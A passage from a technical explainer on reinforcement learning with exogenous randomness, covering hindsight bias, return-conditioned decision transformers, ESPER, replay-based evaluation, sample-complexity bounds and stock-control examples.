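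Sinclair and colleagues prove that, on average, an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q† loses at most the sum of the hindsight biases in the situations it visits. In the coin game, this limit is 0.5 and the actual loss is 0.1.

In one example of harmful bias, three items arrive one at a time. The agent may accept only one and must decide on each item before seeing its value. The first item's value is uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The other two are uniform between 0 and 0.9, with an average of 0.45 each. The higher of those two values is 0.6 on average, so an agent that relies on hindsight values rejects the first item. It must then accept one of the others without seeing its value, and it gets 0.45 on average, which is 0.05 less than the first item would have given. If the agent faces the same problem repeatedly, its total loss grows in proportion to the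 number of repetitions.

Using hindsight values does less harm in many practical problems. In bin packing, items of random size arrive one by one and the agent tries to use as few bins as possible. If the sizes are independent draws from one distribution, the total loss from using hindsight values stays below a fixed limit, however many items arrive. Putting an item in the wrong bin adds at most a few bins, unlike a wrong call in the coin game, which loses the whole prize.

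Sinclair and colleagues also calculated the loss for two small problems. It was at most 2.7% of the best possible score when hiring from a stream of candidates and at most 4.5% when accepting airline bookings. Results like these encouraged them to build a training method, hindsight learning, on Q† values.

### Agents that aim for a target return

The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes a similar mistake without calculating any hindsight optimum. It is a transformer trained on recorded episodes. For each step, it receives the situation and the return, meaning the total reward that the episode went on to earn from that step, and learns to predict the action that the recorded agent took. To use the model, an operator enters a high target return, and it produces the actions that usually accompanied such a return in the records.

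If p(a) is the share of recorded episodes with action a, and p(R | a) is the chance that this action led to return R, a perfectly trained model with target R picks action a with probability

p(a | R) = p(a) p(R | a) / p(R)

where p(R) is the share of all episodes with that return. Suppose half the recorded agents took the sure 0.6 and half called the coin. Every episode with a return of 1 comes from the coin game, so a model with a target of 1 always enters it and averages 0.5.

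A return-conditioned model selects for luck as well as for good decisions. It relies on the coin having matched its call, whereas a hindsight planner relies on a call it could make only after the coin has landed. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which one action always gives a reward of 10 and another gives 100 with probability 1%. With a target of 100, the model takes the gamble and averages 1. The paper calls such a policy inconsistent because its average return differs from its target.

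A model can learn to choose badly from the records even without a rare jackpot. In another of the paper's examples, the better of two slot-machine arms pays out 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the recorded agent pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. In 1,000 pulls, we would expect 90 wins from 100 pulls of the better arm and another 90 from 900 pulls of the worse arm. Half the wins come from each arm, so a model with a target of one win picks each arm with equal probability and wins 50% of the time, when it could win 90% of the time by always picking the better arm.

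A million pulls would give the same proportions, so more data does not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about infinite data. It also summarises a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that return-conditioned learning finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly deterministic events and records that cover expert play. When nothing is random, a sequence of actions that earned a high return once will earn it again, and the Brute relied on this too. Decision transformers were usually tested on Atari games and simulated robots with little or no randomness, so their good results there did not reveal the problem.

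### Gambling, 2048 and Connect Four

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built three tasks that involved more chance. In each, the agent learned only from recorded play, and the best possible average score was 1.

In the gambling task, the recorded agent chose each of three actions equally often. One, the safe action, always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. Of the episodes that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble, so an agent that imitated those episodes perfectly would average 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17.

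The second task is a version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges tiles with equal numbers and a new tile appears at random after each move. The agent scores 1 if it creates a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The records mix games by a trained player with games by one that moves at random.

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into columns, and the first to line up four wins. The opponent in this task plays perfectly, except that when it should play in the rightmost column, it fails to do so 20% of the time. It is therefore stochastic in the sense used earlier. The agent scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

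The agent moves first and can always win with perfect play. It can also stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope the opponent does not block them. Half of the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from a player that only stacks on the right. If the nearly perfect player won every game and the stacking player won one in five, one in six recorded wins would come from stacking. An agent that imitates winning games would therefore sometimes copy the gamble.

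Paster and colleagues compared the decision transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the average value of each action from the records. These are the best average scores that each method reached:

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (disputed) | 0.61 | 0.99 |

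The decision transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain because Paster and colleagues report 0.8 in their results table but put the limit at 0.2 in their text, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. A return-conditioned agent with a simpler network scored 0.24, closer to the figure in the text. If 0.8 is right, the decision transformer scored higher than CQL on this task but lower than ESPER.

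The results for 2048 and the gambling task do not have this problem. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the records to all five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned agent, while ESPER's scores moved closer to its targets.

### Taking luck out of the target

ESPER replaces the return of each recorded episode with the average return of episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. It has three stages:

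1. A neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters.
2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the situation and that average, in place of the episode's own return.

In the coin game, a good sorting would put the episodes into separate clusters for taking the sure payment, calling heads and calling tails. The cluster averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The highest available target is now 0.6, which leads to the right choice, taking the sure payment.

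Sorting the calls is hard because a network could just as easily group all the winning ones together. ESPER prevents this by training the sorting network against a second network that predicts what the environment will do next. Training rewards the sorting network when a cluster's label helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the label helps to predict the environment's response. The network would therefore be penalised for a cluster of winning calls, which would reveal how the coin will land, but not for a cluster of all heads calls.

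Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target adds no information about chance events to what the history already contains. Their method, ESPER, needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and they warn that its training can be sensitive to settings. In a fully deterministic task, each episode can have its own cluster, and ESPER then works like an ordinary return-conditioned agent.

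Dichotomy of control, the method from Yang and colleagues, starts from the same idea but learns a code z that summarises how the episode will continue, instead of reducing each episode to one number. It trains the policy to imitate actions given z. The code may contain information about future actions, but at every step it must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state, given the history and the current action, so knowing z does not help to predict either.

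The restriction covers random rewards as well as random changes of state. ESPER does not account for random rewards, as Yang and colleagues point out. Keeping a code also avoids mixing different behaviours that have the same average return. For example, passing an obstacle on the left may score the same as passing it on the right, so a policy given only the score might start left and then switch to the right.

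Once the agent is trained, the method draws many codes, estimates the average return of each and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates match the returns the policy gets, assuming the records reflect the true probabilities and training is perfect. They also found a counterexample to an early version of ESPER's theory. Paster and colleagues then corrected their theorem, which now requires a policy that remembers the whole history, although they report that policies without memory also work well in practice.

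In experiments with the two slot-machine arms, dichotomy of control came close to the best possible score regardless of how often the recorded agent had pulled the better arm. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and sometimes slides sideways. When the recorded agent took a random action 70% of the time, the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation, while dichotomy of control still learned a reasonable policy. But dichotomy of control cannot combine good parts of different episodes into a better one.

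Another way to remove luck from the target is to count rewards over a shorter period. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to predict the return without seeing the next state and another to predict it with the next state. If the two predictions differ a lot, chance probably had a large influence at that moment. The target then counts rewards only up to the next such moment, and in the uncertain stretches the agent ignores returns and imitates the recorded driver. In a driving simulator, this method's driving score was 5.2 points higher than those of strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points higher in new ones.

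*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) changes the return labels on recorded games so that decision transformers cope better with chance and with an opponent.

### Language-model agents that learn from their successes

Language-model agents usually have no target return, but a common way of training them selects for luck in the same way. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) describes how developers collect runs of an agent, filter them by reward or task completion, and fine-tune a model on the runs that remain. With the two slot-machine arms, keeping only the wins gives the same data as setting a target of one win. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of filter on that problem, though not with a language model, and the resulting policy was also indifferent between the arms.

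Repeating the process can help, with each new policy collecting fresh runs for the developers to filter. In the example where the arms pay out 90% and 10% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by nine. The share of pulls on that arm rises from 10% to 50% after one round, 90% after two and about 99% after three. The outcomes must be fresh each time, since replaying one recorded sequence of payouts would reward memorising it.

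Repeated filtering does not help if the filter keeps only the highest returns. In the example with a 1% chance of 100, only the gamble ever reaches 100, so the filter selects it every round. Yang and colleagues also cite counterexamples in which return-conditioned training fails to converge in random environments, even though the agent keeps collecting new data.

Developers have begun to filter on more than success. *ClawTrack* (2026) argues that filters based on outcomes cannot separate principled reasoning from lucky success. It keeps a run only if the result is correct and an automated grader gives the steps an average score of at least 0.65. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also judges the steps, because a failed run may still contain useful diagnosis and error recovery. Such graders can catch poor reasoning that happened to succeed. With the slot machines,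 however, a grader would need the odds, because without them a pull of the worse arm looks the same as a pull of the better one.

Chance in the outcome can also come from the agent itself, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Divergent Paths* (2026) examines this on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which agents diagnose simulated patients. For each agent, the researchers took 200 runs from cases with mixed results and sampled the final diagnosis again, for a total of 2,000 new diagnoses. The same run could end in a correct diagnosis one time and a wrong one the next. They estimate that even a perfect judge of the runs before the final diagnosis would rank a successful run above a failed one only 89% to 95% of the time. The success labels therefore partly reflect luck here too, although this randomness is not exogenous.

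Averaging several outcomes reduces both kinds of luck. *RRO* (2025) scores a single step by sampling several continuations from it and averaging their final rewards. This reduces the luck from exogenous events only if each continuation draws new events. If the simulator restarts from the same environment seed and repeats the same events, the average will still include the luck of that one trace.

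A lucky or unlucky result can also affect an agent's later choices without retraining, through notes the agent writes for itself. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* using 256 artificial settings, each a recurring task with two tools of known reliability. The experimenter scripted a previous run, including whether its tool succeeded or failed. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next one. That session could read the lesson, the previous run's result and a reliable log of how the tools had performed.

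Sessions given a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Sessions given an irrelevant note, or a lesson from a run in which the better tool had succeeded, chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. Every session also had the log, which was better evidence, so the lesson from the failure sometimes outweighed it.

Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the estimated effect of the lesson was 0.2 percentage points, though Nakayashiki could rule out only an effect of 10 points or more. These agents were therefore quicker to count one unlucky failure against a good tool than one lucky success in favour of a bad one. Fine-tuning on successful runs poses a different risk, because it repeats lucky choices many times and gives the model no log to check them against.

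## What an agent can learn from recorded random traces

The sailor chose badly by copying whichever route was quicker on each day in the log, but replaying the same log for both routes gave the right answer. This kind of replay is the main reason to trust an agent trained on exogenous randomness. It shows how a policy would have performed on events not used in its training, and the result is unbiased under two conditions.

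### When replay is a fair test

To replay a trace ξ against a policy π, start in state x(1) and let the policy choose a(1). The trace supplies ξ(1), the rule f gives x(2), and the reward function gives the first reward. Carrying on to the end of the trace produces a total, R(π; ξ). The average over N traces is

V̂(π) = [R(π; ξ₁) + … + R(π; ξ_N)] / N

Sinclair and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return equals the average of R(π; ξ) over the distribution of traces. So V̂(π) is right on average if the N traces are independent draws from that distribution and nobody used them to choose the policy.

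Replaying an exogenous trace shows what any action would have earned, including actions the agent did not take. This removes the usual reason for exploration, which means trying actions of uncertain value to see what follows. Most records of past decisions are less useful because they contain outcomes only for the actions taken. A hospital's files, for example, show how patients fared under the treatments they received, but not how they would have fared under a policy that treated them differently.

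The first condition is that the agent's actions do not affect the trace. Suppose a fund replays the sale of a million shares at a recorded price of 100, when a sale of that size would have pushed the price down to 95. The replay overstates the proceeds by 5 million. Training makes this worse, because the learner looks for policies that score well in replay and so drifts towards the large trades whose proceeds the replay overstates most. Held-out price records contain the same error, so testing on them will not expose it. Maran and colleagues describe subtracting the cost of the price impact from the reward, but this correction is only as good as the formula for the impact. An opponent who reacts to the agent also breaks the condition, so its recorded moves are no use for replay.

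The second condition is that the rule f, the reward function and the trace itself are known. The shop that recorded 15 sales on a day when 20 customers came does not meet this condition, because it recorded sales rather than demand. If someone treats those sales as demand and replays an order that brings the stock to 20, five units appear to go unsold, although all 20 would have sold. An agent trained on such records learns to keep ordering too little, and it still scores well on held-out records because they have the same flaw.

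### How many traces are enough

Training uses the traces to choose a policy, so the chosen policy's training score is biased. Among many candidates, some will suit the recorded events by luck, and training tends to select them. For a finite set of policies Π, one can calculate how large this bias can be.

Let every return lie between 0 and 1. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that its average over N traces misses its true value V(π) by ε or more:

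P(|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

The chance that this happens to at least one of the policies is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2|Π| exp(−2Nε²), where |Π| is the number of policies. Setting that sum equal to a small δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the set, including the one the learner picks, then has a replayed average within ε of its true value. The policy with the best training score is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best policy in the set, since each of the two scores can be off by at most ε. Sinclair and colleagues state this second bound for returns of up to T, with a loss of at most T√(2 ln(2|Π|/δ)/N).

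The table gives some values for δ = 0.05. Its last row is a version of the earlier coin game with ten tosses per episode. An agent that can respond differently to every history must choose 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 separate calls, so there are 2^1023 possible policies.

| Number of policies | Error with 100 traces | Error with 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
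| 2^1023 | 1.89 | 0.19 |

Going from one policy to a million only doubles the error bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. But a bound of 1.89 is uninformative, since returns between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. With 100 tosses per episode, there are about 10^30 histories, and the bound stays above 1 until there are more than 4 × 10^29 recordings. For a policy class rich enough to store every history, the bound therefore allows the earlier result, in which the agent scores almost perfectly on the recordings but does no better than guessing on new tosses.

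Stock control has less extreme cases. Suppose a shop plans for 30 days, with stock, daily demand and daily orders each between 0 and 20. A base-stock policy orders whatever brings the stock back up to a fixed level, and there are only 21 possible levels. About 340 recorded months reduce the error to 0.1. A policy that may use a different order for every combination of day, stock and last demand is a table with 30 × 21 × 21 = 13,230 entries. Liang and colleagues' count of such policies is then 21^13,230, and the same accuracy takes about two million recorded months.

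The bound covers the worst case, so an empty bound does not mean that a policy has memorised anything. Large networks in the maze experiments could store thousands of arbitrary levels, yet they still learned the general rule when there was one. The first row of the table is the useful one for such networks, because training leaves a single policy to test. Its average score on 100 fresh traces is within 0.14 of its true average with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. Using the same 100 traces to pick the best of 20 saved versions widens the margin to 0.18.

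N is the number of independent traces, and a long record may not contain many of them. A year of hourly data in which each hour depends strongly on the last may be equivalent to far fewer than 8,760 independent draws.

### Why luck slows learning, and how to subtract it

An agent can learn slowly even when it has enough traces. Suppose an action is worth 1 more than its alternative, but random events after either action add or subtract 10 with equal probability. An agent that compares average returns needs about 800 tries of each action before the difference reaches two standard errors. If it could compare both actions under the same events, it would need only one try of each.

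Mao and colleagues built this comparison into policy-gradient methods in 2018. These methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy network after each action by an amount proportional to

∇ log π(a|s) · (R − b)

The first factor is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. *R* is the return that followed, and *b* is a baseline, usually the average return from that situation. The action becomes more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. In the job-assignment task described earlier, the jobs that arrive next can therefore make the agent less likely to repeat a good choice of server.

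Their remedy is an input-dependent baseline b(s, ξ), which depends on both the situation s and the later events ξ. It estimates how well the policy usually does from that situation when these particular jobs arrive. In the example with the ±10 events, if the policy currently picks the two actions equally often, subtracting this baseline always leaves +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one.

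It may look like cheating to use events that the policy cannot see, but the baseline does not change the average adjustment. Fix the situation and the later events, and average the baseline's contribution over the actions:

Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) b(s, ξ) = b(s, ξ) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s, ξ) ∇1 = 0

Both sums run over actions a. The last step holds because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for any parameters. The calculation is valid only if the events are exogenous, so that each action has probability π(a|s) regardless of which events follow. If actions influenced the later events, subtracting a baseline that depends on those events could remove part of the effect the agent is trying to learn.

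In the job-assignment task, the best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue. A standard policy-gradient method struggled to find it. With the input-dependent baseline, the variance of the adjustments was 50 times lower, the test reward was 33% higher, and the policy came close to the shortest-queue rule. Mao and colleagues also report steadier training and better final policies in video streaming and in simulated robots disturbed by wind or moving targets.

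Learning such a baseline takes care because it depends on a whole sequence of future events. In early experiments, a recurrent network that took the sequence as input gave no significant improvement. Repeating each input sequence several times during training worked, either with a separate baseline network for each sequence or with one network that adapts to a new sequence after a few episodes. The baseline is discarded after training, but the policy has still trained on repeated traces. Because this repetition makes memorisation possible, the number of different sequences still matters.

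### Hindsight learning step by step

An input-dependent baseline removes noise from the returns of the agent's own policy. Hindsight learning, the method of Sinclair and colleagues, goes further and replaces those returns with the results of a planner that knows the rest of the trace. It needs a simulator for f and the rewards, a store of recorded traces and an optimiser that can solve the problem when the future is given. Each round of training has five steps:

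1. Draw one recorded trace from the store.
2. Run the current policy on it and note the situations it reaches.
3. In each situation, calculate for every available action the immediate reward plus the best total that anyone could still earn on the rest of this trace.
4. Add these labelled situations to the training data.
5. Update the policy network on all the data collected so far.

The update has two versions. In Hindsight MAC, the network outputs action probabilities, and training shifts them towards actions with high labels. In Hindsight Q-Distillation, the network learns to predict the labels, and the policy takes the action with the highest predicted label.

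The labels in step 3 depend on the future, but the network's inputs do not. When similar situations occur under many traces, the network can only fit the average of their labels, and this average approximates the hindsight value Q† from the previous section. The averaging fails if the network can identify the trace from its inputs, so the method does not specifically prevent memorising.

Step 2 keeps the planner away from situations the policy would never reach. The planner runs only during training, which matters for a cloud provider that must place each virtual machine quickly.

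Sinclair and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method. Its two main parts are a sampling error, which shrinks as traces accumulate, and the hindsight bias, which more data does not remove. Their bound for ordinary reinforcement learning has half the sampling error and no bias term, so ordinary reinforcement learning looks better in theory. But that bound assumes that training finds the best policy for the recorded traces, which is difficult in practice because returns are noisy.

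In a hiring task with ten candidates and a single recorded trace, hindsight learning came within 2.1% of the best possible score, while Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, fell 25.1% short and did no better than accepting the first candidates to arrive. With 100 candidates, hindsight learning fell 2.6% short and Q-learning 3.7%. In airline booking with 100 requests, hindsight learning fell 13.3% short after training on 100 traces, although choosing by exact hindsight values would have fallen only 4.5% short. Sinclair and colleagues attribute the difference to relevant states that training had not reached.

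### Virtual machines on real traces

The larger test is virtual-machine placement, where the aim is to keep as few physical servers active as possible. The baseline is Best Fit, a widely used rule that puts each virtual machine on the server where it leaves the least unused capacity.

In a simplified version with 80 servers, the agent knew how long each virtual machine would run as soon as the request for it arrived. The requests came from one month of real data. Sinclair and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the first half of the month and tested it on 50 one-day traces from the second half.

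| Method | Servers saved compared with Best Fit |
|---|---|
| Planner with full knowledge of the future | 4.96 |
| Hindsight MAC | 4.33 |
| Hindsight Q-Distillation | 3.71 |
| Policy gradient with input-dependent baseline | −0.06 |
| PPO | −0.50 |
| MAC | −0.51 |
| DQN | −0.64 |

The last three are ordinary reinforcement learning methods, and all of them needed more servers than Best Fit. The input-dependent baseline closed most of that gap but did not beat Best Fit. Hindsight MAC saved about 5% of the servers, or 87% of what perfect foresight would have saved. However, the fifty one-day samples come from about two weeks of data, so they must overlap, and the test contains fewer than fifty independent traces.

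The harder version used 88 days of requests from five real clusters, again split in half, and the agent did not know how long the virtual machines would last. Exact planning was too slow at this scale, so a heuristic supplied the labels. The results, again in servers saved compared with Best Fit, were more modest:

| Cluster | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (MAC) | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.27 | 1.34 | −0.37 |
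| Hindsight learning | 3.20 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 2.27 | 0.02 |

The gains from hindsight learning were statistically significant in clusters A, C and D, but there was practically no gain in E. The gains were 0.1% to 0.7% of the servers in use, which Sinclair and colleagues say is still worth millions of dollars to a large provider.

They suggest that the ordinary method overfitted to the request patterns in its training data. That is plausible, but demand also drifted during the test period, so the scores do not show whether the policy memorised old requests or suited old probabilities. Each cluster also had only one test trace, so the significance tests cover the randomness of training and of the starting conditions, but not the chance variation in those particular 44 days.

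### Regret that depends only on the random part

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 study how fast an agent can learn when the only thing it doesn't know is the distribution of the exogenous events. They measure regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes. If regret grows like √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

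For an arbitrary MDP with S states and A actions, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T√(SAK), up to constant factors, and S can be enormous. In a shop where demand, stock and orders run from 0 to 20 and deliveries take five days, the state includes the stock and five outstanding orders, which makes 21^6, or about 86 million, combinations. But demand, the only random part, has 21 possible values.

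The new bounds replace SA with the size of the random part. In the table, m is the number of values an exogenous event can take, and r is the effective dimension, which is at most m. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Result | Regret | Exogenous events |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T√(rK) | Independent, same probabilities at each step, observed |
| Wan and colleagues | Tr√K | Independent, same probabilities at each step, never observed |
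| Maran and colleagues | T²√(mK) + T³m² | Each depends on the one before, observed |
| Liang and colleagues | T²m√K | Each depends on the one before, observed |

All four results assume finitely many exogenous values, known rewards and a known rule for the controllable part of the state. Maran and colleagues allow that rule to be random as long as the agent knows its probabilities. They also estimate the exogenous probabilities separately for each step of the episode, whereas Wan and colleagues pool the observations from all steps because the probabilities in their setting never change.

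The effective dimension r counts only differences that affect the state or the reward. If every request has a size and a customer name but the name affects neither, requests of the same size count as one value. In the stock-control problem, every level of demand has its own effect, so r = m.

Wan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both of their cases, so every learning method has regret of at least this order on some problem. Maran and colleagues also report a matching lower bound, which shows that the dependence on the exogenous part cannot be improved.

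In the shop example, an agent that never observes demand needs about 21 times as many episodes as one that does to bring the bound on its average shortfall down to the same level. Wan and colleagues' hardest case for such an agent shows why. Half of the exogenous values are slightly more likely than the rest, and the agent must guess which half. Its reward is +1 if the value that comes up is in the half it picked and −1 otherwise. An agent that sees the values can count how often each one comes up. If it sees only its reward, it can't tell which part of its guess was right or wrong each time, so it has to work out many small differences from the average rewards of different guesses.

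These savings do not extend to every finite MDP. Any finite MDP can be rewritten in the exogenous form, but that does not make the problem easier, because Wan and colleagues' construction makes a separate random draw for every combination of state and action. With 10 states and 2 actions, that can already mean 10^20 exogenous values for the transitions alone.

### When an agent need not explore

Liang and colleagues ask whether an agent can skip exploration and always take the action that currently looks best. In their simplest case, the agent chooses among A options whose rewards depend on an exogenous event. After each round it sees the event and calculates what every option would have earned, so it can choose the option with the best average so far without needing to explore. With 1,000 options and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the expected shortfall is below 0.06 after 1,000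 rounds. In the same number of rounds, an agent that learned only about the option it chose could have tried each option only once.

For longer problems, their method estimates the exogenous probabilities by counting, computes the best policy for those estimates, follows it for an episode and repeats. The proof is difficult because the agent may never follow the truly best policy and so may have no data on how it performs. They solve this by using replay again, this time within the proof, to work out what the best policy would have done on the traces that occurred. They extend the method to continuous states with approximate value functions, under an additional condition on how well those functions fit the problem.

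Maran and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. Their version of Q-learning uses one observed event to update the value estimates for every controllable state and action at once. For example, a small investor learns about every possible holding and trade from a single price movement.

Both results require the transition rule and the reward function to be known. Liang and colleagues show that if either is unknown, a method that never explores can suffer regret that grows in proportion to K, which means it never catches up. In the familiar example of two slot-machine arms, an agent that gets an unlucky first result from the better arm may never pull it again, and so never correct its mistake.

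These methods can represent a separate action for every state, but their guarantees are still informative, unlike the finite-class bound, because they use the structure of the randomness. If events are independent, an agent can take the first toss from one recording, the second from another and so on. This produces sequences that no recording contains, so a memorised list is useless on them. Sinclair and colleagues recommend such resampling for hindsight learning when events are independent across steps. When events are dependent, resampling destroys real patterns, such as runs of rainy days, and only whole traces are safe to reuse.

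Counting also becomes impractical under long-range dependence. If tomorrow's requests depend on the entire past, the number of histories to estimate grows exponentially with their length. Sinclair and colleagues argue that hindsight learning can do better in this case because it doesn't need to forecast. For example, if two servers are each large enough for all requests, a planner with poor forecasts might spread the load over both, but the hindsight labels on every trace favour using one.

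### Stock control in practice

Wan and colleagues tested their methods on simulated shops, using up to 500 episodes of experience. Their bounds for this problem grow with the number of demand levels but do not depend on the delivery time, whereas a standard bound for Q-learning grows exponentially with the delivery time.

In the first scenario, the optimal policy had an average cost of 110.9. The method that never observes demand averaged 109.0, which is below the optimum only because of sampling error, and the counting method, which does observe demand, averaged 113.6. Q-learning averaged 175.5, about the same as ordering at random (176.0). An agent restricted to base-stock policies learns quickly because the class is small, but the best of these policies averaged 131.0, so the agent stays 18% above the optimum however much data it collects.

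Other scenarios broke the assumptions. When the demand probabilities differed from step to step, the counting method that pooled all steps had a cost of 29.9 against an optimum of 17.3. Its error came from estimating one average distribution where there were several, not from missing demand data or memorisation, and more data would only have made that average more precise. A version with separate counts for each step came close to the optimum. When each demand depended strongly on the one before, both counting methods and both methods that never observe demand had costs between 10% and 18% above the optimum, but they still did better than Q-learning.

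The newsvendor problem, stock control reduced to a single day, shows what can go wrong when the exogenous part is not small. A seller buys newspapers in the morning, loses 1 for each one left over and 3 for each customer who goes away without one. Let demand be uniform between 0 and 100. Ordering a papers then costs on average

a²/200 + 3(100 − a)²/200

which is lowest at a = 75, where it equals 37.5. With 100 days on record, the seller can order the amount that would have been enough on 75 of them. This is typically off by about four papers and raises the average cost only to about 37.9.

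Now suppose a neural network also receives the temperature, pressure and humidity to several decimal places, none of which affects sales. No two days have the same readings, so a large enough network can memorise each day's demand and reach a training cost of zero. If it treats a new day like the most similar day on record, its order is effectively another random draw between 0 and 100. The order and the actual demand then differ by 33.3 on average, and the order is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average cost is 33.3 × (1 + 3)/2, or about 67.

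The bounds can't be used to predict whether a particular network will fail, but they do show the cause. With the weather included, the number of possible exogenous values is practically unlimited, and any guarantee that grows with that number is useless. Leaving the weather out doesn't always help, since it may be the best predictor of demand for an ice-cream seller. Replaying days that neither policy trained on shows that the network would do worse, costing about 67 a day against about 38 for the fixed order.

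## Inferring changed probabilities or hedging against them

Replaying recorded traces is a fair test only if new events follow the same probabilities as the recorded ones. If they change, a policy can do badly without having memorised anything, like the rock-paper-scissors player that kept choosing paper after its opponent switched to scissors.

Consider a haulage firm whose agent sends one lorry a day, either over a mountain pass or along a valley road. The pass earns 1 on a calm day and −5 if a storm closes it, while the valley road always earns 0.3. The agent must choose before it knows the day's weather. If the chance of a storm is p, the pass earns on average

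(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

| Chance of a storm | Pass | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 11.7% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | −0.2 | 0.3 |

An agent trained at a storm rate of 10% learns to take the pass, and tests on unseen years with the same rate confirm that choice. If the rate then doubles, the agent loses 0.2 a day when it could earn 0.3. Even a rise of two percentage points would make the pass the wrong choice.

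### Counting storms

An agent that keeps a record of the weather can work out whether the rate has changed. Suppose the rate is either 10% or 20%, and the agent starts with some odds on the higher one. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies those odds each day by how much likelier that day's weather is at 20% than at 10%. A storm doubles the odds, and a calm day multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. After n days with k storms,

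new odds = old odds × 2^k × (8/9)^(n − k)

About six calm days cancel out one storm.

The agent can reasonably act on this belief before it is certain. If it gives the higher rate a probability of w, the pass has an expected value of 0.4(1 − w) − 0.2w, or 0.4 − 0.6w, which drops below the valley road's 0.3 once w exceeds 1/6. The threshold is low because using the valley road needlessly loses only 0.1 a day, while using the pass at the higher storm rate loses 0.5.

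Telling the rates apart reliably takes much longer. Suppose the agent counts storms for n days and then names the rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In a normal distribution, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 5% lie that far below it. The cutoff must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above the expected count for the lower rate and 1.645 below the expected count for the higher one, which gives

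n = [1.645 × (√(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 133

In 133 days we would expect about 13 storms at a daily rate of 10% and 27 at 20%, and the cutoff for choosing between the two rates is 19. An agent that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs roughly 70 days on average. An agent that picks the better-supported rate after 30 days is wrong 18% of the time if the true rate is 10%, and 26% of the time if it is 20%. Large changes can be detected much sooner, and 13 days are enough to tell 10% from 50%.

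These figures assume the agent knows when to start counting. If it averages over its whole record and has already seen 1,000 days at 10%, the average takes about 200 days at 20% to pass the tipping point of 11.7%. An average over the last 100 days would typically pass that point after 17 days, but it would also be above it about 30% of the time when nothing had changed.

The agent can at least count storms from either road. If it heard about them only from drivers on the pass, it would stop learning about storms once it switched to the valley road, and would never find out if the storm rate fell again.

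Training does not teach an agent to count storms if every episode has the same storm rate, because counting does not increase its reward. Domain randomisation can address this by varying the simulator's settings between episodes. Suppose each 30-day episode has a rate of 10% or 20% with equal probability. A policy without memory does best by always taking the valley road, which scores 9 points. A policy with memory can start in the valley and move to the pass once w falls below 1/6, which takes 14 calm days in a row from the start. At the lower rate, this happens in only 23% of episodes, and the switch then adds an average of 1.6 points over the remaining 16 days. In a much longer episode, the same policy would gain nearly 0.1 points a day whenever the rate was low.

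### When a visible task has something hidden

An agent may need to adapt even if the probabilities have not changed. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that marks their enclosure. The robot learns to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is the better strategy.

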